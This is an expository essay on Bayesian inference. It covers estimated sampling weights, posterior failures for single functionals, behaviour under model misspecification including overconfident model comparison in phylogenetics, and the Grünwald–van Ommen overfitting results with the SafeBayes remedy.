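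Having to estimate the weights creates a second problem. In one simulation, the data were 200 observations from a biased normal population and 50 from the target population. Over 100 repetitions, 90% credible intervals for the mean covered the true value 89% of the time with the exact weights, but only 62% of the time with weights from a trained classifier. The typical error with classifier weights was 1.11, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary Bayesian analysis of the 50 target observations alone. A researcher who designed the sampling knows the weights and avoids this problem.

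The meaning of the weighted posterior is also unclear. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that posteriors built from a general loss function are rules for choosing decisions and describe beliefs only when the loss is the usual log-loss. On that view, the interval around 0.5 is a useful estimate, but not necessarily what a rational person should believe after seeing the data.

### Good estimates of a function, bad estimates of a number

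Ritov and colleagues think the sampling example is one case of a wider problem. With some priors, the posterior can contract around a whole function at the best possible rate and still give a bad estimate of some simple summary of that function.

They demonstrate this in the white noise model, a simplified form of function estimation. The unknown function is a list of coefficients β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, for instance those of a Fourier series. The statistician observes every coefficient with an independent normal error of variance 1/n, and knows that β_i lies between −1/i and 1/i. (They also treat other rates of decrease.)

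With n = 10,000, each error has a standard deviation of 0.01. Beyond the hundredth coefficient, the possible values are smaller than the noise. A good estimate of the whole function keeps the first hundred observations and sets all later coefficients to zero, which gives a total squared error of at most about 0.02. If the prior respects the bounds, the posterior similarly shrinks the later coefficients almost to their prior means.

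Suppose the statistician wants to estimate a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weights g_i whose squares sum to one. Applying the weights directly to the noisy observations gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.01. A Bayesian using the prior just described cannot do this, because the posterior mean of a weighted sum is always the weighted sum of the posterior means. If those means are all slightly too small, the errors add up.

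For example, let β_i = 1/i, and let the weights be zero up to the 200th coefficient and 14.1/i after that. The true sum is 0.071. If the prior treats the coefficients as independent and symmetric around zero, a lemma of Ritov and colleagues shows that the posterior mean of the sum is too low by at least 0.065 on average. This bias is more than six times the standard error of the simple estimate. With a million observations and weights that start after the 2,000th coefficient, it is at least 20 times the standard error. Ritov and colleagues also prove that for every prior that respects the bounds, some combination of weights and coefficients makes the error large compared with 1/√n.

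A Bayesian would reply that the prior makes such combinations very unlikely, since the weights have to line up with the unknown coefficients. Harmeling and Toussaint had made this objection about the sampling example, arguing that an accidental correlation between π and θ is improbable if someone chooses them independently. Ritov and colleagues answer that two independent sequences are often strongly correlated if neighbouring values within each are similar. For instance, the correlation between two independent random walks can take almost any value between −1 and 1, however long the walks are.

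They tested this with two unrelated images that come with Matlab, one of a simulated jet of fluid and the other of a human spine. The 110,100 pixels of the first image were the unknown coefficients, to which they added noise with a variance of 169. The pixels of the second were the weights. Their Bayesian estimate treated the coefficients as independent normal variables with the correct variance, 316, and the result looked much cleaner than the noisy image. (These variances imply that the mean squared error per pixel fell from 169 to about 110. Ritov and colleagues call this a 65% reduction, but 65% seems to be the ratio of the two errors.) In 1,000 simulations, the weighted sum computed from the noisy image had a typical error of 1.04. The sum computed from the Bayesian image had a typical error of 19.01, nearly all of it bias.

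A statistician who knows the weights in advance can avoid this by rotating the coordinates so that the weighted sum becomes the first coefficient, then giving that coefficient a flat prior. This produces good estimates of both the sum and the function, but the same posterior fails for other sums. Ritov and colleagues also show that a prior can in principle balance two goals, though it must be built from the loss functions for both. Ritov takes this as evidence that such priors cannot represent beliefs, since a person's beliefs about a function should not depend on which summary of it someone asks for.

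A regression example is closer to statistical practice. Let Y = bX + s(U) + noise, where b is the number to be estimated and s is an unknown function of a second covariate U. The average of X at each value of U is also unknown; call it a(U). Ritov and colleagues cite a theorem that b can be estimated to within order 1/√n exactly when the smoothness exponents of s and a add up to more than 1/2. If a is smooth enough only on some intervals of U, a frequentist who knows which ones can discard the data from the others. But the likelihood separates a from b and s, as it separated π earlier. With independent priors, knowledge of a therefore does not change the posterior for b, and the intervals where a is too rough bias it.

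### When the posterior for a single number is reliable

These failures occur only when the unknown part is rough or very high-dimensional. Ritov and colleagues say that if θ belongs to a smooth model with finitely many parameters, the Bayesian estimate of ψ is efficient and necessarily better than Horvitz–Thompson. They expect the same for sets of very smooth functions, and cite *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2010), which extends the finite-dimensional theorem to a parameter of interest in a model with an infinite-dimensional unknown part.

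Castillo and Rousseau (2013), in *A Bernstein-von Mises theorem for smooth functionals in semiparametric models*, study numbers computed from an unknown function that change almost linearly when the function changes slightly. Under two conditions, the posterior for such a number is approximately normal with the correct centre and width, as in the finite-dimensional case. The first is that the posterior contracts around the true function fast enough to make the non-linear part of the change small compared with 1/√n. The second, which limits bias, is that the prior stays almost the same when we shift every function by a step of order 1/√n in the direction that is hardest to detect for a given change in the number.

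A weighted sum in the white noise model is exactly linear, so only the second condition matters. If we are estimating the first coefficient, β₁, the shift is 0.01 and the prior range runs from −1 to 1, so the prior barely changes and the posterior for β₁ is close to a normal distribution centred on the observation. For the sum that failed, the shift moves each coefficient beyond the 200th by 7% of its prior range. If the priors are uniform, the original and shifted priors overlap by 93% at each of these coefficients. The joint overlap is below 0.1% over a hundred of them and zero over all of them.

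The same condition explains why the prior in the sampling example uses the term τ/π(x) in the log-odds. The critical direction there, in log-odds, is 1/π(x). If the cells are independent, a shift in this direction changes the prior drastically because it moves a million cells together. With the term τ/π(x) and a spread-out prior on τ, the same shift changes only one number, and only slightly. Robins and Wasserman recommend improved versions of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator that cannot exceed 1 and make better use of the covariates, and these versions include a term of the same form.

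## Where the posterior goes when every model is wrong

The convergence theorems discussed so far require the model to contain the truth, or densities arbitrarily close to it. Few models in use meet this requirement. Jewson (2026) reviews the subject in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* and points out that more data generally can't correct a wrong likelihood. The posterior still concentrates, and the law of large numbers determines where.

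### Why the closest hypotheses win

Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer considers only two hypotheses: that the chance of heads is 0.42, or that it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.42 by 0.42/0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.58/0.4. The log-odds fall by 0.357 with each head and rise by 0.372 with each tail, an average rise of 0.0074 per toss. After 10,000 tosses, the odds are typically around 10^32 to 1 in favour of 0.42.

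The figure of 0.0074 is the difference between two KL divergences from the fair coin, 0.0204 for the hypothesis of 0.6 and 0.0130 for that of 0.42. The same holds for any hypotheses Q and R with finite divergences when the data are independent draws from P:

(1/n) × ln[likelihood(Q) ÷ likelihood(R)] → KL(P, R) − KL(P, Q)

With finitely many hypotheses, this limit applies to every pair at once, and the prior contributes only a fixed factor. The weight of every hypothesis except the KL-closest ones therefore falls exponentially.

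The posterior doesn't show that both hypotheses are false. Over 10,000 tosses, the likelihood of 0.42 is typically lower than that of a fair coin by a factor of e^130, and the likelihood of 0.6 is lower by a factor of e^204. Normalizing cancels the loss they share, so the posterior makes 0.42 nearly certain.

### Infinitely many hypotheses

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, extended this result to general parameter sets. Under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to the set of KL-closest parameters, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set can have more than one member, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior weights on the members never converge. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for the posterior to converge to a single point and showed that it does so under mild assumptions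 for exponential models, which include the coin and the normal distribution.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) treats models whose unknown is a whole function or distribution. The proof of Schwartz's theorem does not carry over directly to misspecified models, because it relies on the expected likelihood ratio of a wrong density to the truth being at most 1. When the truth is outside the model, wrong densities are instead compared with f*, the density in the model closest to the truth, and the expected ratio can exceed 1.

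This happens even in a simple model. Suppose the model contains all normal distributions with variance 1, and the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 9. The closest member has mean 0. Compared with it, a mean of θ lowers the log-likelihood by an average of θ²/2 per observation. But the expected likelihood ratio per observation is e^(4θ²), or 2.7 for θ = 0.5, because rare large observations make the ratio very large. Taking the square root of the ratio, which was enough for the tempered posterior in a correct model, still leaves an expected value above 1. A smaller power is enough. When the ratio is raised to the power 1/18, its expected value is e^(−θ²/72), which is below 1 for any nonzero θ.

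Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem allows for such powers. It assumes that f* has a finite KL divergence from the truth and that the expected ratio f/f* is finite for every f in the model. Two further conditions resemble those of Ghosal and colleagues for correct models:

- The prior probability near f* must be at least e^(−Lnε_n²) for some constant L. "Near" has the same meaning as for correct models, but with the log-likelihood loss measured relative to f*.
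- For every ε above ε_n, at most e^(nε_n²) convex sets must cover the densities at distance between ε and 2ε from f*. Every density f in these sets must have some power α between 0 and 1 for which the expected value of (f/f*)^α is at most e^(−ε²/4).

The posterior then puts almost all its weight within a multiple of ε_n of f*. Consistency without a rate requires only that the prior give positive probability to each such neighbourhood of f* and that the number of covering sets be finite for distances above any fixed ε. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior-mass condition alone is not enough.

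The theorem is easier to apply when the model is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If the expected value of f/f* were above 1, mixing a little of f into f* would reduce the KL divergence, so f* would not be the closest density. The expected ratio is therefore at most 1, and the closest density is unique if it exists. Kleijn and van der Vaart apply this to mixtures of normal distributions with variance 1 and means in a bounded interval, with a Dirichlet prior on the mixing distribution. The posterior contracts around the closest mixture at a rate of log n/√n if the true density is at most a fixed multiple of that mixture.

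### What "closest" promises

The KL-closest distribution has the best average log score in the model: no other member gives a higher average log-probability to new data from the same source. Jewson describes a justification for the posterior that relies on this score and does not require the model to be true. Among all distributions q over the parameters, the posterior minimises

average under q of [−ln likelihood(θ)] + KL(q, prior)

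This follows because the sum equals KL(q, posterior) plus a constant. The posterior is therefore a compromise between fit, measured by the log score, and closeness to the prior. In Jewson's view, the posterior remains valid under misspecification for anyone who accepts this criterion.

A model with a good log score can still give the wrong value for a particular quantity. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the closest normal distribution has the correct mean and variance, both 1. But it gives 16% probability to negative waiting times and puts the median at 1, when the true median is 0.69. Waits longer than 5 are about 200 times as common as this normal distribution predicts.

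Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression analysis that wrongly assumes normal errors can still converge to the correct regression function, much as least squares does, provided the model contains that function. Suppose instead that the true curve is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model contains only straight lines. The posterior would concentrate on the closest line, y = x − 1/6. This line is never off by more than 0.17 in that range, but at x = 3 it predicts 2.83 when the correct value is 9. Its good average score would hold only for new values of x distributed like the old ones.

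Outliers can also move the closest distribution a long way, because the log score heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a value that occurs. If 99% of an instrument's readings are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a fault makes the other 1% exactly 100, the closest normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 1, one standard deviation from the centre of the good readings. Jewson reports that Bayesians have traditionally responded by using heavier-tailed models, and more recently by replacing the log score with losses that limit the influence of outliers. Under misspecification, different losses lead to different parameter values, so the statistician has to decide which value is relevant.

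Econometricians call the closest parameter "pseudo-true". *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) notes that statistical guarantees for this parameter do not establish how it relates to the quantity an economist wanted to know. It quotes Halbert White's 1982 warning that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

### Credible intervals of the wrong width

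Even when the closest parameter is the one we want, the posterior can misstate how precisely the data determine it. In the normal model with variance 1, a normal prior with variance τ² gives a posterior variance of 1/(n + 1/τ²), as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive in *The Bayesian Way*. This variance depends on the sample size n but not on the observed values, so the credible interval has the same width however scattered the observations are.

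With a wide prior, the 95% credible interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96/√n. If the true variance is 9, the sample mean has a standard deviation of 3/√n, so the interval extends 0.65 of a standard deviation on either side and covers the true mean about 49% of the time. More data narrow the interval, but the sample mean's standard deviation shrinks at the same rate, so coverage stays at 49%. Coverage would be 16% with a true variance of 100 and 99.99% with a true variance of 0.25.

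Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the general result for smooth models with finitely many parameters. Under conditions comparable to those of the original Bernstein–von Mises theorem, with the closest parameter θ* in place of the truth, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*. Across repeated samples, however, the estimate itself has approximately the variance

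V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ ÷ n

where J is the variance of the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at θ*. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. In a correct model, J and V both equal the Fisher information, so the two variances agree. In the example, V = 1 and J = 9. According to *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), the sandwich variance is also the lower bound for unbiased estimators of θ* in regular models when the true distribution is unknown.

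Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and the sandwich variance. He proves that decisions about θ* based on it generally have a lower average loss in large samples. For example, suppose a forecaster reports an interval for the true mean and loses 1 per unit of its length and 40 per unit by which it misses the mean. Reporting the central 95% interval of any posterior minimises the expected loss under that posterior. With 100 observations of variance 9, the average loss is 4.10 using the ordinary posterior and 1.40 using Müller's.

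A learning rate of 1/9 would produce the same interval here. But in a model with two unknown means, where the assumed variance of 1 is wrong for one measurement and right for the other, it would triple the width of both intervals when only one needs widening. Jewson notes that in general no single learning rate can match the sandwich variance for all parameters. Some newer methods match it by adjusting the curvature of the log-likelihood or by replacing the log-likelihood with a quadratic form based on its slope.

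These corrections make the interval reliable only for θ*. With 10,000 readings from the faulty instrument, the sandwich interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. Such intervals contain the closest mean, 1, about 95% of the time, but almost never contain the centre of the good readings.

### False certainty about which model is right

The misspecified posterior can be even more misleading when it compares separate models. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidates for its probability of heads are 0.4 and 0.6. Both have a KL divergence of 0.0204, so the data favour neither on average. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the log-odds for 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log-odds are therefore a random walk without drift, and their typical distance from zero grows like √n.

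After 10,000 tosses, one standard deviation of this walk is 40.5. An ordinary sample from a fair coin, with 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 for the hypothesis of 0.6. If the observer had included 0.5 among the candidates, the same data would have favoured it over 0.6 by a factor of about 10^80.

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) calculated how often the posterior stays moderate in this example. The last column gives the odds at one standard deviation of the walk.

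| Tosses | Samples with both posteriors between 1% and 99% | Odds at one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 370,000 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 4 × 10^17 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 5 × 10^55 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 10^176 to 1 |

In the limit, one hypothesis gets a posterior probability of one in half of all samples, and the other hypothesis does in the other half. Yang and Zhu prove that this can also happen when the models have free parameters. It occurs whenever two models with the same number of parameters are equally far from the truth and their best-fitting versions make different predictions. If the best-fitting versions coincide, the posterior probability still varies from sample to sample, but it does not approach zero or one. That case is less harmful because both models lead to the same conclusion about the data.

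Two real models are rarely exactly equally wrong, but nearly equal ones cause the same problem until there is a lot of data. In the comparison of 0.42 with 0.6, the log-odds drift towards 0.42 by an average of 0.0074 per toss, with a standard deviation of 0.364 per toss. The accumulated drift equals one standard deviation of the accumulated noise only after about 2,400 tosses. Yang and Zhu found that after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of samples. This share stays above 1% until about 11,600 tosses. If the difference in KL divergence were ten times smaller, the drift would need about a hundred times as much data to overtake the noise.

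### Evolutionary trees and other applications

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees from DNA often give a tree nearly 100% probability, even when other genes or other assumptions about evolution support a different tree just as strongly. Biologists commonly print only the probabilities below 100%, since most are 100%.

In one simulation, four species descended from a star tree, which has no internal branch and so does not group the species into pairs. The analysis allowed only the three trees that do, and it assumed that all positions in the DNA evolve at the same rate, although the simulated rates varied. The three trees are equally wrong by symmetry, so a biologist would hope for a third of the posterior probability on each. With the longest sequences, one of the three trees got more than 99% of the probability in 97% of the data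 sets. Steel and Matsen (2007) had already proved for three species that the probabilities do not converge to one third each, in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences*.

Yang and Zhu also simulated data from a tree with a very short internal branch, so one of the candidate trees was correct. Given enough data, the posterior must concentrate on that tree, because its model is slightly less wrong than the others. With 10,000 DNA positions, however, the analysis gave a wrong tree more than 99% probability in 16.6% of data sets. A competing explanation for the excessive certainty is that neighbouring positions evolve together and so carry less information than the model assumes. Yang and Zhu reply that this should affect protein-coding genes most, whereas the most extreme probabilities come from non-coding DNA.

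Other fields have similar problems. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a comparison of nine versions of an influential macroeconomic model, in which one version had received 99% of the posterior probability. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resampled data sets, a single version received more than 99%, but five different versions did so across those data sets. They found the same instability in a study of how brain regions process speech.

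For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log-odds between two models. It grows when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has much flexibility that the other lacks, and when both underestimate the noise. Comparing a few widely different models, as is usually advised, therefore makes overconfidence more likely, unless the comparison also includes many intermediate models.

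### Averaging posteriors over resampled data

Resampling can also be a remedy. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) studies a method that draws many new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, computes the posterior for each and averages the posteriors. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, about 84% of the resampled data sets contain more heads than tails. The averaged posterior probability that the chance of heads is 0.6 is therefore about 84%, whereas the ordinary posterior probability is within one part in 10^17 of 100%.

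If two models fit equally well and each resampled data set is as large as the original, the distribution of the averaged probability across samples approaches uniform between 0 and 1. The averaged probability then exceeds 99% for one of the two models in only 2% of samples, whereas the ordinary posterior does so in 91% of samples after 10,000 tosses. Averaging is much safer, but the averaged probability still varies between samples that contain no evidence favoring either model.

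Averaging also widens credible intervals. *Variational bagging* (2025) develops the idea for approximate posteriors. In the normal example with true variance 9, the averaged posterior has variance 10/n, which raises coverage from 49% to about 96%. When the assumed variance of 1 is correct, the averaged posterior has variance 2/n and coverage is 99.4%, so the interval is wider than necessary.

Yang and Zhu discuss remedies that change the prior instead. Giving the star tree positive prior probability resolves the paradox, just as adding 0.5 does for the coin, but biologists may not find such a tree plausible. Making the prior favour ever shorter internal branches as the data set grows also helps, although a prior that depends on the sample size is not Bayesian in the usual sense. Both methods are extremely sensitive to the prior chosen.

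One can also accept the extreme probabilities as correct given the candidates, and blame the user for leaving out the true one. Yang and Zhu consider this position legitimate but think an inference method should not be so sensitive to the assumed model. The user can at least check each candidate against the data separately. This is easy for the coin, since 5,050 heads is 19 standard deviations below the 6,000 expected under the winning hypothesis. A test devised by David Cox should likewise reject every candidate evolutionary tree, but biologists seldom use it because there are so many possible trees and each requires heavy simulation.

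## How a wrong model can make Bayesian inference overfit

If the prior gives positive probability to the truth, the posterior converges to it by Doob's theorem. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification Under Misspecification*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior can fail to converge to the KL-closest distribution even if the prior gives that distribution positive probability. In their example, the posterior never concentrates on the closest distribution, even if that distribution starts with 99% of the prior probability.

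### Classifiers that fit by luck

A classifier predicts a label, 0 or 1, from the features of an example. To apply Bayes' rule, Grünwald and Langford turn each classifier into a probability distribution by assuming that it errs with the same probability θ on every example. The prior combines weights on the classifiers with a continuous density for θ. The details here follow the 2004 version of their paper.

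The classifiers form a countable list, but the full model is uncountable because θ can take any value between 0 and 1. The failure does not depend on the model being uncountable. *Safe learning* (Grünwald, 2010) describes the example with a countable family of distributions and a prior probability such as one half on a distribution close to the truth.

Suppose the good classifier errs on 20% of examples. Every other classifier is bad: it is right on the easy 40% of examples, but on the hard 60% each of its predictions is in effect a separate fair coin toss, independent of the other classifiers, so its overall error rate is 30%. The good classifier with θ = 0.2 gives the unique distribution in the model that is closest to the true one in KL divergence.

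A thousand examples include about 600 hard ones. A given bad classifier gets all of these right with probability 2^−600, so the first lucky one that does typically appears around position 2^600 in the list. If the good classifier gets half the prior and the k-th bad one gets a weight roughly proportional to 1/(k × (log₂ k)²), the lucky classifier has a prior weight of about 2^−619. But it fits every label, while the good classifier makes 200 mistakes and gives the labels a probability of at most 2^−722. After averaging over a uniform prior on θ, the posterior odds are around 10^30 to 1 in favour of the lucky classifier.

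This classifier fit the earlier examples by chance and still errs on 30% of new ones. As more data arrive, it eventually makes mistakes, but by then other bad classifiers further down the list have fit every example so far. Grünwald and Langford prove that for all large samples, with probability tending to one, the most probable classifier is a bad one.

The construction works for any error rate of the bad classifiers below H(μ)/2, where μ is the error rate of the good classifier and H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ) is the entropy of its errors in bits. For μ = 20%, the bad classifiers' error rate can come arbitrarily close to 36.1%, which is 16.1 percentage points above μ. No other value of μ allows a larger gap. For μ = 5%, the limit is 14.3%. Averaging all the classifiers by their posterior weights does not help if the bad ones are wrong on slightly more than half of the hard examples.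 Grünwald and Langford show that the Bayesian classifier's long-run share of mistakes cannot exceed H(μ), which is 28.6% for μ = 5%.

The result needs a prior whose weights fall slowly along the list. If they fall like 1/k², the limit drops to H(μ)/4. The construction then gives no gap for μ = 20%, but for μ = 5% the bad error rate can still reach 7.2%.

Selecting the classifier with the lowest Occam's razor bound avoids the problem while using the same prior. The bound is a classifier's observed error rate plus a penalty, the square root of (ln(1/P) + ln m)/(2m), where P is the classifier's prior weight and m is the number of examples. In the example above, the bound is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 for the good classifier and 0 + 0.47 = 0.47 for the lucky one. This method converges to the best error rate for every prior that gives all the classifiers positive weight.

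The features of the bad classifiers reveal which examples are easy, so the good classifier is arguably a poor target. Grünwald and Langford therefore give a variant in which the good classifier is always right on easy examples and wrong on a third of the hard ones, and no rule can do better. The posterior still fails in this variant, even though the model's only mistake is to assume that easy and hard examples are equally noisy.

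### Regression with points that are too easy

The same mistake causes trouble in linear regression with ordinary priors. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data with the regression function

Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise

In the correct-model experiment, the covariates are independent standard normal variables and the noise is normal with variance 1/40. In the wrong-model experiment, each observation depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, all the covariates and the response are zero. On tails, the observation follows the equation above with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance is again 1/40. The all-zero points lie on the true regression function, so there are no outliers.

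The Bayesian analysis averages over models that use the first p covariates, for p from 0 to 50. The prior weight of p is proportional to 1/((p + 2) × ln²(p + 2)), and a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results. Given the noise variance σ², the coefficients have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance σ². The prior on σ² is an inverse gamma distribution with parameters 1 and 1/40. The article prints the second parameter as 40, but its supplement gives 1/40 and explains the choice. All the models assume the noise variance is the same everywhere. The KL-closest distribution in the model has the correct four coefficients and variance 1/40, and it also gives the model's best squared-error predictions.

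Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. With the correct model, the posterior soon concentrated on the right covariates and predicted well. With the exact points, it moved to models with more and more covariates as data accumulated, and it predicted badly. According to their supplement, the squared error averaged about three times the optimum over the first 100 observations. The posterior was also overconfident, because the errors it predicted were smaller than its actual errors.

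A simplified case shows why. Suppose the true regression function is zero, and compare a model with 50 covariates to one with none, leaving out the intercept. If y lists the responses and the matrix X lists the covariates, the evidence for a model under these priors is proportional to

det(I + XXᵀ)^(−1/2) × [1/40 + ½ yᵀ(I + XXᵀ)^(−1) y]^(−(1 + n/2))

The determinant lowers the evidence when the prior is spread over many coefficients. The bracket measures how badly the model fits, and its exponent grows with the number of observations, n. With 60 observations, 30 of them exact, 50 coefficients can fit the 30 noisy points almost perfectly, which makes the bracket about 13 times smaller. The exponent is 31 because it counts all 60 observations, so the better fit multiplies the evidence by about 10^35, while the determinant divides it by only about 10^23. The model with 50 covariates can use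 a very small noise variance, which raises the probability density it assigns to the 30 exact points, even though any coefficients would fit those points.

If all 60 points are noisy, 50 coefficients shrink the bracket only by a factor of four. The gain is then about 10^19 and the penalty about 10^38, so the odds strongly favor the simple model. The table gives approximate typical odds for other sample sizes.

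| Observations | 50 covariates, half the points exact | 100 covariates, half the points exact | 50 covariates, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10^12 to 1 for | 10^13 to 1 for | 10^20 to 1 against |
| 100 | 10^8 to 1 for | 10^25 to 1 for | 10^32 to 1 against |
| 200 | 10^18 to 1 against | 10^17 to 1 for | 10^44 to 1 against |
| 300 | 10^26 to 1 against | 10^31 to 1 against | 10^49 to 1 against |

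The values from a single sample can differ from these by several powers of ten, so with 100 observations the comparison for 50 covariates can favor either model. The prior on the number of covariates changes the odds by a factor of at most a few thousand.

More data can make the predictions worse before they get better. In the model with 50 covariates, the expected squared error rises from about 2.2 times the optimum after 60 observations to 4.1 times after 100. With 100 covariates, it rises from 1.9 times after 100 observations to 5.5 times after 200.

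In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the posterior eventually recovered with at most 50 covariates, but it took much more data when they allowed 100. They expect that with infinitely many covariates it would never recover. They did not prove this, and they say that finite experiments cannot establish formal inconsistency. They do show that infinitely many covariates would violate a condition of a known consistency theorem for wrong models.

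The failure also occurred when polynomials replaced the independent covariates, and in Bayesian ridge regression, which uses a single model with all 50 covariates. It was milder when the easy points had a small variance of their own. One published prior worked well when half the points were exact, but failed when slightly more than half were. Several standard non-Bayesian methods for choosing the number of covariates had severe problems with the same data.

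The exact points are artificial, and Grünwald and van Ommen call their experiment "evilly chosen". But they cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found similar overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution data from London. The noise in both data sets appears to vary.

### Hypercompression

These results seem to conflict with a bound that Andrew Barron proved. The total evidence is at least the prior weight of the closest distribution times its likelihood. If that weight is one half, the cumulative log-loss of Bayesian prediction (the negative log-probability it gives the data) can exceed that of the closest distribution by at most ln 2, or 0.69. In the regression experiment, the coefficients and the variance are continuous, so the bound on this excess grows with n, but only like 3 ln n. This holds however wrong the model is. Bayesian prediction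 must therefore do almost as well as the closest distribution in log-loss, even though the posterior concentrates on distributions that are far worse.

This is possible because Bayesian prediction averages the distributions in the posterior, and the average may lie outside the model. Suppose half the observations have x = 0 and y = 0, and the other half have x = 1 and y equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each member of the model predicts a normal distribution with mean b × x and the same standard deviation at every x. The best member has slope b = 0 and variance 0.5. A mixture could instead give 70% weight to a bad member with slope +1 and 30% to another with slope −1, both with standard deviation 0.5.

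| Prediction | Average log-loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Slope +1 alone | 2.23 | 1.00 |
| Slope −1 alone | 2.23 | 1.00 |
| Best single member | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Mixture of the two bad members | 0.62 | 0.58 |

When x = 1, each bad member is badly wrong half the time, but the mixture always gives a reasonable density to the value that occurs. When x = 0, both bad members predict zero with a smaller spread than the best member, so they also do better there. The mixture has two peaks at x = 1 and one peak at x = 0, a shape that no normal distribution with constant spread can have.

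A convex model would contain every mixture of its members, so no mixture could beat the best member. This model is not convex, and the mixture has a much better log-loss than the best member. But its squared error is worse, because its average prediction at x = 1 is 0.4 instead of the true mean, 0. Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when Bayesian prediction beats the best single distribution in cumulative log-loss. The name comes from data compression, where a lower log-loss means a shorter code.

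With only these three distributions, the posterior would soon give almost no weight to the two bad ones. In a very large model, others can replace them. Many combinations of coefficients fit all the data so far and agree exactly at the easy points, but disagree about the next noisy point. In the classification example, the lucky classifiers likewise agree on easy examples and split about evenly on hard ones, so their average loses about one bit on each hard example and almost nothing on the rest. This comes to 0.60 bits per example, compared with 0.72 for the good classifier.

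In the regression experiment, Bayesian prediction had a lower cumulative log-loss than the best single distribution until about the 100th observation. Near the 90th, the difference was more than 30. If the prior and the model were right, Bayesian prediction would beat a distribution drawn from the prior by K or more with probability at most e^(−K), which is about 10^−13 for K = 30. So a difference this large is strong evidence that something is wrong with the model. Standard Bayesian prediction still does very well on log-loss, so someone who wants only a low log-loss can ignore the problem. But its estimates of the regression function and of its own accuracy are unreliable.

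### SafeBayes

A tempered posterior can avoid this failure. In the simplified regression with 60 observations, a learning rate of one half reduces the exponent of the bracket from 31 to 16. This changes the odds for the model with 50 covariates from 10^12 to 1 in favor to about 10^5 to 1 against.

The right learning rate depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. Grünwald's SafeBayes method therefore tries several rates and chooses the one whose posteriors best predict each next observation. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far. It then averages the log-loss on the next observation over the distributions in the model, weighted by this posterior. SafeBayes chooses the rate with the smallest total loss. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 rates between 1 and 1/256.

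The random draw matters because scoring the averaged prediction instead would reward hypercompression and tend to select a rate near one. In the example with two slopes, the mixture has a log-loss of 0.62, but a random draw from it has an expected log-loss of 2.23, worse than the best member's 1.07. A second version of SafeBayes scores the single distribution whose parameters are the posterior means. In the example, that distribution has slope 0.4 and a log-loss of 1.39, so this version would not favour the mixture either.

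Both versions work because a small enough learning rate removes the advantage of the mixtures. In the regression model, when the learning rate is below a critical value, the tempered posterior is identical to an ordinary posterior in a modified model that contains the truth, so the usual consistency theorems apply. The smaller rate slows learning by a constant factor.

In the wrong-model experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as in the correct-model experiment to reach the same squared error, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. Allowing 100 covariates instead of 50 hardly affected its performance. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes at model averaging but better at ridge regression, because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied. Choosing the learning rate by maximising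 the evidence, a common Bayesian approach, failed badly in the wrong-model ridge experiment.

The theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. According to the supplement, Grünwald's 2012 proof for SafeBayes requires a fixed upper bound on the likelihood ratio between any two distributions in the model, which normal regression violates. The proof also applies to the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes up to n, which few people would use. Later theorems by Grünwald and Mehta do not need the bound when the learning rate is below the critical value, but they do not show that SafeBayes finds such a rate. In 2020, De Heide and colleagues extended the theory to generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. They proved that, for suitable learning rates, the posterior concentrates around the best approximation even when the noise is badly misspecified, if the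 true distribution has exponential tails.

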